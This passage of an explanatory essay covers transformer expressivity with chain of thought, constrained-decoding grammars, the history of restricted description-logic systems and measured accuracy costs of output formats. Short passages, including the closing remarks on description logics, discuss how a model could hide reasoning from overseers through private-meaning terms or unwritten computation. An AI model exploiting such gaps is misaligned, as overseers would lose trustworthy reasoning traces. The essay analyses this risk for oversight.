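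Reachability is probably not one of them. It is among the hardest problems in a class called NL, so if it were in TC⁰, the two classes would be equal. Most theorists doubt this, but as of Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, nobody had even ruled out that TC⁰ equals P, which contains NL. Such questions may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, though that result does not separate TC⁰ from NL.

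The limit applies only to large inputs. A transformer can follow a short chain by doubling the number of links it spans at each layer. If one layer has connected A to F and F to D, the next can connect A to D. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates that, under simplified rules for attention, L layers can follow between about $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ links. Ten layers would follow between about 512 and 19,683, far more than the seven-ward example needs.

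### What written steps add

A model reads its intermediate tokens back before it produces the next one, so each token adds another pass through all the layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of these steps. The table combines its results with a tighter bound for a logarithmic number of steps from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta.

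| Intermediate steps for an input of n tokens | Problems a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, moving one cell at a time. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction in which it moved on each tape. The transformer never writes out the full tapes, so to find the symbol at the current position, it adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads what the machine wrote then. A fixed number of layers can do this. For reachability,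 the method takes a number of steps proportional to n².

Shorter traces can work, but only down to a limit. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved that reachability needs a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the number of links, in a simplified model where only a limited amount of information can flow from earlier text into each new token. They also tested GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, on networks of 5 to 101 points. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to chance as the networks grew, while with reasoning on, the model was nearly perfect and its token count grew roughly in line with the size of the network.

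The need for written steps helps overseers, because a trace is more likely to be faithful if the model could not have found the answer without it. But this argument only covers ordinary transformers. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. With enough blank tokens as workspace, these models can solve reachability in a number of repetitions proportional to log n, so they could find the answer without writing any steps to check.

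### The theorem about output grammars

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, applied these results to constrained decoding. They wanted to explain why models often lose accuracy when they have to answer in a strict format. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns a grammar $G_c$ that allows only finitely many strings. It states that for any transformer $\mathcal{L}$ with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, there are threshold circuits $Th_n$ of constant depth such that

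$$\mathcal{L}_{G_c}(x)=Th_n(x)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ of length } n,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{G_c}(x)$ is what the model writes under the grammar. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite set of strings has a longest member, so the model never writes more than some fixed number N of tokens.
2. By the 2022 theorem, a circuit of some constant depth C can compute each token. Blocking the forbidden tokens only requires multiplying by a list of zeros and ones as long as the vocabulary.
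3. Stacking N of these circuits gives a depth of about N × C, which does not depend on n.

Lemma 3.2 restates Merrill and Sabharwal's result that, for any Turing machine, some transformer can simulate t(n) of its steps in t(n) tokens, where t is a polynomial. Together, the two results imply that a transformer can solve reachability if its output is unrestricted, but that no transformer can under a yes-or-no grammar unless TC⁰ equals NL.

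The theorem also covers a form with twenty tick boxes, because the form does not get longer when the hospital adds wards, but it does not cover a form with a free-text field, which can hold infinitely many strings. Banerjee and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to infinite grammars. It clearly extends to some, such as a grammar that lets a model write any number of dots before its answer. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens have exactly the power of TC⁰. Blank tokens let a model do more work in parallel, as *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) explains, but they don't add steps that build on one another. For reachability, the tokens have to record intermediate results. Blank tokens can still help with problems inside TC⁰, and *Let's Think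 Dot by Dot* (2024) reports some that transformers learned to solve only with such filler.

### A rigid format that keeps the model's full power

Banerjee and colleagues then show how to repair a grammar G by adding a reasoning part in front of the answer:

$$G_a\to R_M\,G,\qquad R_M\to S\,R_M\mid S,\qquad S\to\overline{\gamma_{(1)}}\mid\cdots\mid\overline{\gamma_{(l)}}$$

Each symbol $\overline{\gamma}$ is one possible record of a Turing machine's step, as described above. The set of possible records is finite and doesn't depend on the input's length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's encoding, a machine with ten states, three symbols and one work tape needs at most 10 × 3² × 3³ = 2,430 of them. According to Proposition 3.3, for any machine that halts in polynomially many steps, some transformer writes the machine's correct output under this grammar. (The published version of the grammar's second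 rule lacks the final "| S", without which the reasoning could never end.)

This format is very rigid. The model cannot write any English before its answer, yet it can still solve every problem in P. The loss in Proposition 3.1 therefore comes from forbidding intermediate steps, not from strict syntax.

The grammar accepts any sequence of records, including nonsense, so checking the steps takes a second program. That program can keep its own copy of the tapes and test whether each record is what the machine's rules require at that point. Each test is quick, but a program that can do this could just as well run the machine itself. A format designed for the problem is more useful. For the wards, it might look like this:

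```
reach C from A
reach E from A
reach F from C
reach B from F
reach D from B
yes
```

For each line, a checker tests whether the link is on the list and whether the trace had already reached the ward where that link starts. The same lines can show that a patient from A cannot end up in G, provided the checker also finds that no link leads from a reached ward to an unreached one. In large networks, the model may also need lines for links it examined and rejected, because the lower bound of Tomlinson and colleagues grows with the number of links rather than the number of wards.

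A format has to allow dead ends, such as the line about E, even though they contribute nothing to the "yes". Allowing only the successful route, A→C→F→B→D, would make the certificate shorter but bring back the loss. The model would have to choose C over E with its first token, which requires working out which of them leads to D, and that is again a reachability problem.

### CRANE in practice

Banerjee and colleagues tested a method that is looser than the grammar in their proof. The model reasons in ordinary text, and the constraint applies only between the markers << and >>. The researchers ran nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on GSM-Symbolic. This is a set of school mathematics problems in which variables replace the numbers and the answer is a formula.

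| Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic (%) | Average of the nine models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free answer, no reasoning | 27.0 | 27 | 12 | 37 |
| Constrained answer, no reasoning | 28.3 | 29 | 13 | 38 |
| Free reasoning and free answer | 31.6 | 29 | 21 | 43 |
| CRANE | 36.7 | 38 | 31 | 46 |

When the models did not reason, the grammar did not lower their performance on average. The lack of reasoning held them back. This fits the theorem's explanation, although the theorem does not strictly apply to short school problems. CRANE also produced fewer malformed formulas than free reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, 94% of CRANE's formulas were well formed, compared with 82% for free reasoning.

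They also tested three models on FOLIO, a set of 203 problems that the models had to translate into first-order logic. Here the constrained baseline could reason in comments, and it beat free generation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the constrained baseline scored 39%, free generation 32% and CRANE 46%.

None of these experiments tested the effect of constraining the reasoning, because CRANE leaves it unconstrained. *SEVerA* (2026), a paper on AI agents with verified behaviour, similarly keeps the model's power by removing the reasoning tokens before checking any constraint. The guarantees from both methods cover only the answer, not how the model reached it.

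### Whether models can learn such formats

Proposition 3.3 guarantees only that suitable weights exist for a transformer built to imitate one particular machine. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their proofs do not show that training would find such weights. Experiments on small models provide some encouraging evidence. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random networks of 5 to 35 points. The models answered every reachability question correctly with traces that spelled out a systematic search, but without traces their accuracy was about chance on all but the smallest networks.

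Larger models don't always follow a method that would work. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told the model to count the ones in a string step by step to decide whether they outnumbered the zeros. The model often refused or jumped to a wrong total, although it solved the same task almost perfectly with internal reasoning switched on.

The other open problem is length. A Turing machine's transcript for a list of 300 links could take roughly 300², or 90,000, steps. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on networks of about that size when its prompt asked for 200 words of reasoning in ordinary English. A format like the one for the wards would be much shorter than the transcript, but someone has to design one for each kind of problem. Leaving out steps to save space is risky. When Amiri and colleagues trained models to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones,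 traces that gave every second or third step worked, but sparser ones generally did not.

### How this differs from restricting a description logic

Restricting a description logic reduces the computation a checker needs. For example, removing one constructor from FL makes subsumption solvable in quadratic time. An output grammar restricts the reasoner instead, and may not help the checker at all. If a model can only write "yes", the checker has to solve the whole problem itself to verify the answer.

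Requiring every line of a trace to be an EL axiom would make the trace much easier to check. The model could no longer state the hospital's rules B and C, but it would not fall back to TC⁰, because it could still write the intermediate steps that a yes-or-no grammar rules out. EL can express rules such as "every elderly patient who is drowsy needs observation". Working out what follows from a set of such rules, known as Horn clauses, is among the hardest problems in P, and a model can do it by writing down each consequence as it finds it.

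A single restriction can also make traces easier to check while limiting what the model can compute. If a format allows at most ten short lines, a program can check any trace quickly, but the model can again solve only problems in TC⁰ because its trace can't grow with the problem.

Transformers that write polynomially many steps can decide exactly the problems in P. Subsumption in ALC with general axioms is provably outside P, so no transformer can decide it with traces of polynomial length, even with no restriction on what it writes.

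## The record of description-logic systems in use

Since the 1980s, engineers have used description-logic systems for medical terminology, telephone equipment and many other purposes. Their reports give some evidence of how often hard questions come up in practice and what people do when a smaller language lacks something they need.

### KL-ONE and the restricted language thesis

Most of these systems descend from KL-ONE, which dates from the late 1970s. Its central operation is classification. When a user defines a new concept, the program compares it with the existing ones and places it in a hierarchy, below every more general concept and above every more specific one. This exposes duplicate and contradictory definitions and helps answer questions. If someone asks for the area of a three-sided polygon, the program classifies it as a triangle and uses the area formula stored for triangles.

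KL-ONE's designers wanted users to be able to define almost anything. According to *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (Doyle and Patil, 1991), the language included a way to relate the parts of a concept to one another using nearly all of logic, but nobody fully implemented it. KL-ONE's successors, including NIKL, KRYPTON, KANDOR and BACK, kept only a small part of it.

Doyle and Patil attribute to Levesque and Brachman an argument in favour of such cuts. They call its conclusion the restricted language thesis:

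1. Users can depend on a knowledge base only if its inferences are sound and complete.
2. A general-purpose system must be fast enough for the most critical applications.
3. The cost of classification should determine the design of the language, because classification is the most expensive thing most systems do and is as hard as inference in general.
4. Therefore, a general-purpose system should leave out every construct that would make complete classification take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

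The argument only works if there is no other way to get speed. Parallel computers make a program faster on average but do not guarantee its worst-case speed, so they are not enough when a life depends on the answer. If the program is incomplete, a definition may have a weaker meaning in the program than the user intended.

Levesque and Brachman took a milder position in their 1985 paper. They called restriction a pseudo-solution too, since no real solution can exist. They preferred it because a program could still calculate exactly what a restricted knowledge base implies. They also wrote that no language is simply better than another, and recommended systems that combine several languages, each with its own method of inference. Doyle and Patil were answering the 1987 version of the paper.

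### Doyle and Patil's reply

Doyle and Patil had seen NIKL in use on medical knowledge, and they list ten kinds of ordinary concept that languages like it could not define. Three examples show the range:

- A legally employable person in the United States is someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant. This needs "or".
- Essential hypertension is high blood pressure that is not due to any of the known causes. This needs "not".
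- A person is at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk. This definition refers to itself.

ALC, which has "or" and "not", can define the first two. The third is difficult even for first-order logic. Suppose Ana and Ben are in contact only with each other and neither is infected. The definition allows both to count as at risk, each because of the other. First-order logic can't rule this out because it has no way to require a chain of contacts that ends with an infected person.

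If users cannot define a concept, they can still enter it as a primitive, a name without a full definition. Every knowledge base needs some primitives. For example, nobody can give exact conditions for being a cat, so a program will not classify an animal as a black cat from its fur, claws and colour unless someone also states that it is a cat. But restrictions on the language add what Doyle and Patil call "fake" primitives, concepts that have definitions the language cannot express. If essential hypertension is a primitive, a program given the facts that a patient has high blood pressure and none of its known causes will not infer the diagnosis.

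Ira Haimowitz, Patil and Peter Szolovits rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing disorders of the body's acids and salts, in NIKL. Doyle and Patil report that fewer than a third of ABEL's concepts were classifiable. The rest were primitives, but the figure does not show how many of them a richer language could have defined, because it groups concepts that NIKL could not define with concepts like "cat" that have no full definition.

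Some of NIKL's features were misleading as well as weak. Users could declare that two concepts had no instances in common and that together they covered a third, but NIKL's classifier ignored these declarations. If a user relied on them to define "unhappy" as the part of "emotional state" that is not "happy", the classifier merged "unhappy" with "emotional state", because nothing else distinguished the two.

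Users who needed more than a primitive had to build their own mechanisms outside the language. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis, originally represented cause and effect in the same way, so they could share other software, such as an English text generator. NIKL could not represent much of what they needed. The people who translated them into NIKL invented different workarounds, so the programs were no longer compatible.

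Workarounds can also bring back the slow inference that the restriction was meant to prevent. Stephen Smoliar and William Swartout found working around NIKL's restrictions so burdensome that they developed a more expressive language to replace it. A classifier for such a language must be either incomplete or very slow on some inputs. KRYPTON, which Brachman and Levesque helped to design, had a similar problem from the start. Baader, Horrocks and Sattler explain that it had a second component, which accepted any first-order formula, for knowledge that its restricted component could not express. Reasoning about those formulas required a general theorem prover, which was slow and might never halt.

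Doyle and Patil conclude that no language suits every purpose. If a language can express what every application needs, classification will be too slow in some of them, but restricting the language enough to make classification fast in all of them will leave some without concepts they need.

### Their other objections

KL-ONE's successors also separated definitions from facts about the world and used only definitions in classification. Doyle and Patil object that many useful classes depend on facts. For example, a treatable disease is one that has a treatment, and penicillin made syphilis treatable without changing what syphilis is. A classifier that uses only definitions will never place syphilis under "treatable disease" unless someone adds treatability to the definition of syphilis by hand. Designers of later description logics largely accepted this objection, since their systems use general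 axioms in classification.

Doyle and Patil also suggest limiting a construct instead of banning it. English speakers can put one clause inside another, but listeners lose track after three or four levels, so a grammar that stops there loses little. A knowledge base could similarly allow only a few "or"s. If it has at most ten, each with two options, a program has to consider at most 1,024 cases.

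They argue that requiring completeness prevents people from storing definitions that the program cannot yet fully classify. A database accepts any record, and students learn formulas long before they can work out what follows from them. A knowledge base that rejects such definitions is therefore less useful for storing information than a plain database.

Their most general objection is that worst-case time is the wrong measure. The value of an answer depends on the question, how reliable the answer is and when it arrives, and usually declines gradually with delay. They would judge a system by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probability. They compare a good system to a librarian, who might answer at once, decline to help, or offer to help if the reader can wait.

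As evidence, they point out that NIKL's classifier takes exponential time in the worst case but was quick in practice. The worst case arises when every concept has a full definition, but most concepts in real knowledge bases were primitive (not fully defined), so the classifier had little to search. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because if a richer language let users define concepts they had left primitive only because they couldn't express the definitions, the classifier would have more to search and might lose some of its speed.

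### What defenders of restriction can answer

One answer is to present a restricted system as suitable only for some purposes, as the designers of CLASSIC, a description-logic system from AT&T Bell Laboratories, did. *Living with CLASSIC* (Brachman, McGuinness and colleagues, 1991) describes it as one component of a larger application, in which other modules would make the more complicated inferences. The paper also lists situations in which people should not use CLASSIC, such as when an application constantly refers to everything that is *not* an instance of some concept, or depends heavily on default assumptions.

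The incomplete inference that Doyle and Patil recommend is also hard to describe to users. Borgida and Patel-Schneider, in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic*, call this the major difficulty with the approach, because other engineers then cannot build something with known properties on top of the system. McGuinness and Patel-Schneider (1998), in *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems*, note that an incomplete system can miss the inferences that would expose a contradiction, so an inconsistent description stays in the knowledge base.

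Restricting the language can also make the limits of a check easier to see. If a hospital writes rule B in a small language and rule A as a separate program, a reviewer can see that the logic checker does not cover rule A. If both rules are in a rich language with an incomplete checker, they look equally well checked. But this advantage depends on users putting their workarounds where a reviewer can find them, and the users of XPLAIN and ABEL did not do this in any standard way.

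### CLASSIC at AT&T

CLASSIC's language has "and", "all", limits on numbers, lists of named individuals and a few other constructs, but no general "or" or "not". Its best-known application is PROSE, which Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. PROSE worked out the parts for orders of telephone equipment. One product, a system for routing digital signals, had up to nine cabinets of thirteen types and perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations.

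Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. PROSE could produce a valid order at the push of a button, and a price quote for a full set of nine cabinets in a few minutes. It could also check customers' own orders. A clerk typed in the list of parts, and PROSE used the same knowledge base to test whether they made a valid configuration.

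Wright and colleagues write that the lack of "not" and true "or" caused no major problems in encoding the products. They liken consistency checking to programming in a strongly typed language, where the compiler catches many mistakes. They contrast PROSE with R1, an earlier program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. By some estimates R1 had as many as 6,000 rules, and 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year, which made it expensive to maintain.

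But PROSE did not stay entirely inside CLASSIC's language. It could call functions in the programming language C to test individuals and to calculate the consequences of rules. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots, which two kinds of circuit pack had to share:

$$\text{signal packs}\le 7-\text{monitoring packs}$$

This is simple arithmetic, but it relates the numbers of two different things, and CLASSIC could compare a number only with a constant. PROSE instead used a computed rule. Its formula was in the knowledge base, but a general routine outside the logic evaluated it.

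CLASSIC lets users attach a test function to a concept. The function returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for any individual. Brachman and colleagues explain what users lose by relying on these functions. CLASSIC's own language cannot express "at least two of the drinks in the picnic basket are white wines", because the designers left out that kind of counting to keep inference tractable. A programmer can write a test function for this condition, and CLASSIC then correctly recognises baskets that pass the test. But CLASSIC cannot reason about what the function contains, so it cannot infer that every basket with at least three full-bodied white wines also has at least two white wines.

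Users can also work around the lack of "not". In a knowledge base with only two grapes, Chardonnay and Semillon, a user can define a non-Chardonnay wine as one made only from Semillon. If somebody later adds Riesling, the definition wrongly excludes Riesling wines. A test function for "not a Chardonnay" avoids this problem, but CLASSIC then does not detect that "a Chardonnay that is not a Chardonnay" is contradictory.

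One trick for default values breaks CLASSIC's rules for test functions, and Brachman and colleagues tell readers to use it with "extreme caution". They also advise anyone who needs many of these tricks to consider a different system. This is sensible advice for engineers who can still choose their tools, but it is harder to follow if the knowledge base already exists or an overseer has imposed the language.

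*Description Logic in Practice* (McGuinness 1995) reports that over 85 universities had received CLASSIC and that many internal AT&T projects used it. Some of its configurators were still in service at Lucent in 1998. However, McGuinness and Patel-Schneider attribute much of this success to features that have little to do with the choice of logic. AT&T could not field the PROSE configurator until CLASSIC had a C version that could recover from contradictions, and PROSE could not spread widely until CLASSIC could explain its conclusions. Even then, the project would have ended without a special tool for updating product knowledge.

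The explanations had to be short as well as correct. In a demonstration that configured home stereo systems, the description of one stereo could fill four pages. The designers added a way to specify which facts were interesting, which reduced what users saw by a factor of ten in at least one application.

### LOOM, KRIS and FaCT

Borgida and Patel-Schneider describe three responses to the early intractability results. The table also includes Ian Horrocks's FaCT, a later system that took the same approach as KRIS.

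| System | Language | Inference | Main difficulty for users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLASSIC | small | complete under a special semantics | they must write some rules as outside code |
| LOOM | rich | deliberately incomplete | they cannot easily tell which conclusions it misses |
| KRIS | fairly rich | complete | they cannot predict when it will finish |
| FaCT | fairly rich | complete | the same, though much less often |

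CLASSIC, which had a small language, was the fastest of the systems that researchers compared in 1992. But a small language did not guarantee a correct program. KANDOR missed inferences for several years before Nebel (1988) found the errors, and CANDIDE missed inferences too. Anyone who relies on a restricted language because a program can check it completely also needs a proof that the program does so.

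*Using an Expressive Description Logic* (Horrocks, 1998) presents FaCT and attributes the slow acceptance of description logics to their limited expressiveness and intractable algorithms. FaCT uses a tableau algorithm to test whether C subsumes D. The algorithm tries to construct an example of a D that is not a C, and if every attempt ends in a contradiction, C subsumes D.

General axioms make this search enormous if the program handles them in the obvious way. Take an axiom for the hospital:

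$$\text{PostOp}\sqcap\exists\text{prescribed.Morphine}\sqsubseteq\text{NeedsObservation}$$

For every object in the example, even a drug or a doctor, the program has to choose between making the left side false and making the right side true. A hundred such axioms would give $2^{100}$ combinations of choices for each object.

FaCT reduces the number of choices by rewriting the axiom, a technique called absorption:

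$$\text{PostOp}\sqsubseteq\text{NeedsObservation}\sqcup\neg\exists\text{prescribed.Morphine}$$

The two versions mean the same thing, but the program can now ignore the axiom until it meets an object with the label PostOp.

Horrocks wanted to classify GALEN, a large medical ontology (a set of definitions and axioms for a subject). Even with absorption, the search effectively never ended. He then added methods from programs that solve propositional logic problems, including smart backtracking. When the program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and returns directly to those, instead of trying new options for choices that made no difference. With these methods, FaCT classified the core of GALEN in under 400 seconds.

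This was good evidence against ruling out a language because of its worst case, but it was limited because the full GALEN ontology was much larger and FaCT could not classify it. FaCT also did not support GALEN's axioms about chains of roles, and it interpreted GALEN's inverse roles only weakly.

In 2009, Yevgeny Kazakov published a procedure that could classify all of GALEN. The procedure works for ontologies that never require reasoning by cases, and GALEN is one of them. GALEN therefore uses little of the expressive power that makes tableau algorithms slow, although it uses several constructs that EL lacks.

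### OWL and its profiles

The World Wide Web Consortium adopted the ontology language OWL as a web standard in 2004. OWL's main version, OWL DL, was a very expressive description logic that was still decidable. The Consortium chose the approach of KRIS and FaCT, which combined a rich language with complete inference but gave no guarantee of fast inference.

OWL 2 followed in 2009 and kept a rich language, but it also defined three smaller ones, called profiles. Each drops different constructs to make a particular job fast:

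- OWL 2 EL extends the description logic EL and suits very large terminologies.
- OWL 2 QL lets a program turn a question about an ontology into an ordinary database query.
- OWL 2 RL suits programs that apply if-then rules to data.

This arrangement is close to what Levesque and Brachman recommended in 1985, when they encouraged researchers to study many positions on the tradeoff instead of looking for one best language. It also reflects Doyle and Patil's conclusion that no single restriction suits every application. The user, who knows what the application needs to express, now chooses the restriction.

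### SNOMED CT

The largest success of a small language is probably SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals in many countries use in patient records. It has more than 350,000 concepts, and its definitions fit within OWL 2 EL. Slightly simplified, a typical one looks like this:

$$\text{Appendicitis}\equiv\text{Disease}\sqcap\exists\text{site.Appendix}\sqcap\exists\text{change.Inflammation}$$

Kazakov, Markus Krötzsch and František Simančík reported in 2011 that their program ELK could classify SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds. FaCT had taken minutes to classify the much smaller core of GALEN, though on older computers. At ELK's speed, editors can reclassify the whole terminology after every change.

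OWL 2 EL can also express something that Doyle and Patil had specifically asked for. They wanted to tell a classifier that a disease of part of an organ is a disease of the organ, so that it would place diseases of the nephrons, which are parts of the kidney, under kidney disease. An axiom about a chain of roles does this:

$$\text{site}\circ\text{partOf}\sqsubseteq\text{site}$$

If a disease is located in a nephron, and every nephron is part of a kidney, then the disease is also located in a kidney. FaCT could not use the kind of axiom needed for this inference, even though its language was richer in other ways. A tractable language can therefore meet some needs that a language requiring more computation does not.

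"Not" is still missing. Essential hypertension has to be a primitive in EL, as it was in NIKL. The lack is more serious for patient records, because doctors often need to record that a patient does not have something. SNOMED CT handles this with a special value, "known absent", which an entry can attach to a finding. Two such entries might look like this in simplified form:

$$\text{NoPneumonia}\equiv\exists\text{finding.Pneumonia}\sqcap\exists\text{context.KnownAbsent}$$

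$$\text{NoLungDisease}\equiv\exists\text{finding.LungDisease}\sqcap\exists\text{context.KnownAbsent}$$

An EL classifier treats "known absent" as a name like any other, although a person reads it as reversing the meaning of the entry. Because pneumonia is a lung disease, the classifier infers that NoLungDisease subsumes NoPneumonia. It therefore counts a patient without pneumonia as a patient without lung disease, even though the patient might have asthma. The correct inference is that a patient without lung disease doesn't have pneumonia.

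The error here comes from trying to express "not" in a language that has no negation. The classifier's inference is sound, complete and fast, and a certificate for the conclusion would pass any checker. Software that uses these entries has to handle absence separately, outside the logic. The hospital's rule C, that a patient has no allergy, would have the same problem.

### What the history can establish without a control group

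Nobody has built the same large application in both a small language and a rich one and compared the results. Individual systems can still provide counterexamples to general claims. PROSE shows that a language without "or" and "not" can be useful in practice, and FaCT's result on GALEN shows that a language with an exponential worst case can be usable for a real ontology.

It is much weaker evidence about which approach is better, because people chose their languages to suit their problems. AT&T's products came with written rules about which parts fit together, and the company's own laboratory had developed CLASSIC. Medical concepts often lack exact definitions, and Haimowitz and his colleagues were translating a program designed for a different language. If the two teams had swapped languages, both might have reported different results.

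The translation of XPLAIN and ABEL into NIKL is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same two programs existed before and after it. It shows that the restriction had a drawback, but Doyle and Patil do not report whether NIKL's classifier offset this by catching any errors.

Tests of running time also have a selection problem. In the 2015 OWL Reasoner Evaluation, 14 programs competed on ontologies that people had built for their own purposes, which are more realistic than artificial worst cases. But people tend to rewrite or abandon an ontology that their software cannot classify, so the ones that survive are probably easier than what their authors first wanted to write.

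Defenders of restriction can fairly claim that complete checking in a small language works at a very large scale if the language fits the subject. Their case is stronger for EL than for the languages of the 1980s, because EL keeps the constructs that medical terminologies use most. Doyle and Patil's side can claim that users still need "or", "not" and arithmetic when a language lacks them. Users then express these through primitives, special values or outside code, and the checker's guarantees do not cover what those workarounds mean.

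Overseers who restrict a model's reasoning should expect similar workarounds. They could look for some by counting the undefined terms and the calls to outside programs in a trace, then testing whether the conclusions depend on them. A term with a private meaning, like "known absent", is harder to find because every line that contains it is well formed. Unlike an engineer at AT&T, a model may also be able to do the missing reasoning without writing it anywhere.

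## Experiments on what output formats cost in accuracy

The proofs about output grammars concern idealised models and very large inputs. They can't tell a hospital how many more mistakes its assistant would make if it had to fill in a form. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by giving models the same questions with and without a required format. The accuracy a model loses is the format cost. Most of the tests use JSON, a notation for data with named fields:

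```
{"reason": "Ibuprofen is unsafe in kidney disease.", "answer": "interaction"}
```

### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A constrained decoder sets the probability of each token that would break the grammar to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

$$p_C(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_t\text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

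Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $p$ is the model's own probability, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for others. $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose the assistant must answer "interaction" or "no interaction" about one of Ana's drugs. The model's first token is "interaction" with probability 0.4 and "no" with probability 0.6. After "no", it would continue with "record of this drug" with probability 0.9 and "interaction" with probability 0.1. The grammar allows "no" as a first token but then blocks "record".

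| Answer | No constraint | Constrained decoding | Model's own proportions, allowed answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| interaction | 40% | 40% | 87% |
| no interaction | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| no record of this drug | 54% | 0% | 0% |

The decoder doesn't look ahead when it allows the model to write "no", so a response that would probably have admitted ignorance will probably give an all-clear instead. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls such decoding myopic. Other researchers have designed decoders that approximate the last column, because computing it exactly is intractable for realistic grammars.

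### The dispute over the first results

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large losses in accuracy. It compared free text with prompts that asked for a format and with JSON mode, a setting in which the provider's software is supposed to guarantee valid JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77% in free text, 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields, and 30% in JSON mode. On Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of several names, it scored 57%, 25% and 2%, in the same order.

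On classification tasks, however, restricting the output format often improved accuracy. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, it was right 42% of the time in free text and 85% of the time in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers.

Some of the accuracy losses have simple explanations. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to Last Letter put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before it had reasoned. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified JSON fields, but 60% of its JSON replies on that task had parsing errors, so most of the fall may come from these errors rather than from worse mathematics.

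Will Kurt works at .txt, a company that builds tools for constrained decoding. In *Say What You Mean*, he points out that one of the JSON-mode prompts never mentioned JSON and told the model to use a tool without naming one. He reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored higher than unconstrained output on each: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The differences are small, he tested only one model, and he has a commercial interest in the result, but his criticism of the prompts is sound. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports further mistakes, including a prompt that told models to choose from "four" options and then listed seven.

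The method of marking answers can affect measured accuracy more than the output format does. Kurt marked one set of recorded Llama answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, got accuracies from 55% to 90% for a single set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K by changing only the extraction rule. A study that extracts answers less reliably from one format than from another can report that a format lowers accuracy when it doesn't.

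### Prompt or decoder?

Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In one condition, the prompt asked for the format but nothing enforced it. In another, a constrained decoder enforced the format with the same prompt. When they graded the mathematics answers with a language model instead of automatic answer extraction, the measured loss in accuracy fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

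The table gives the average change in accuracy from free text, in percentage points, over the three reasoning tasks.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
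| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the first six models, which have open weights, Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons with free text, one for each combination of model, task, format and decoder setting. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

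Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for the format. With the fullest prompt, which included a grammar and examples, asking for the format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, the effect appeared before the decoder enforced anything.

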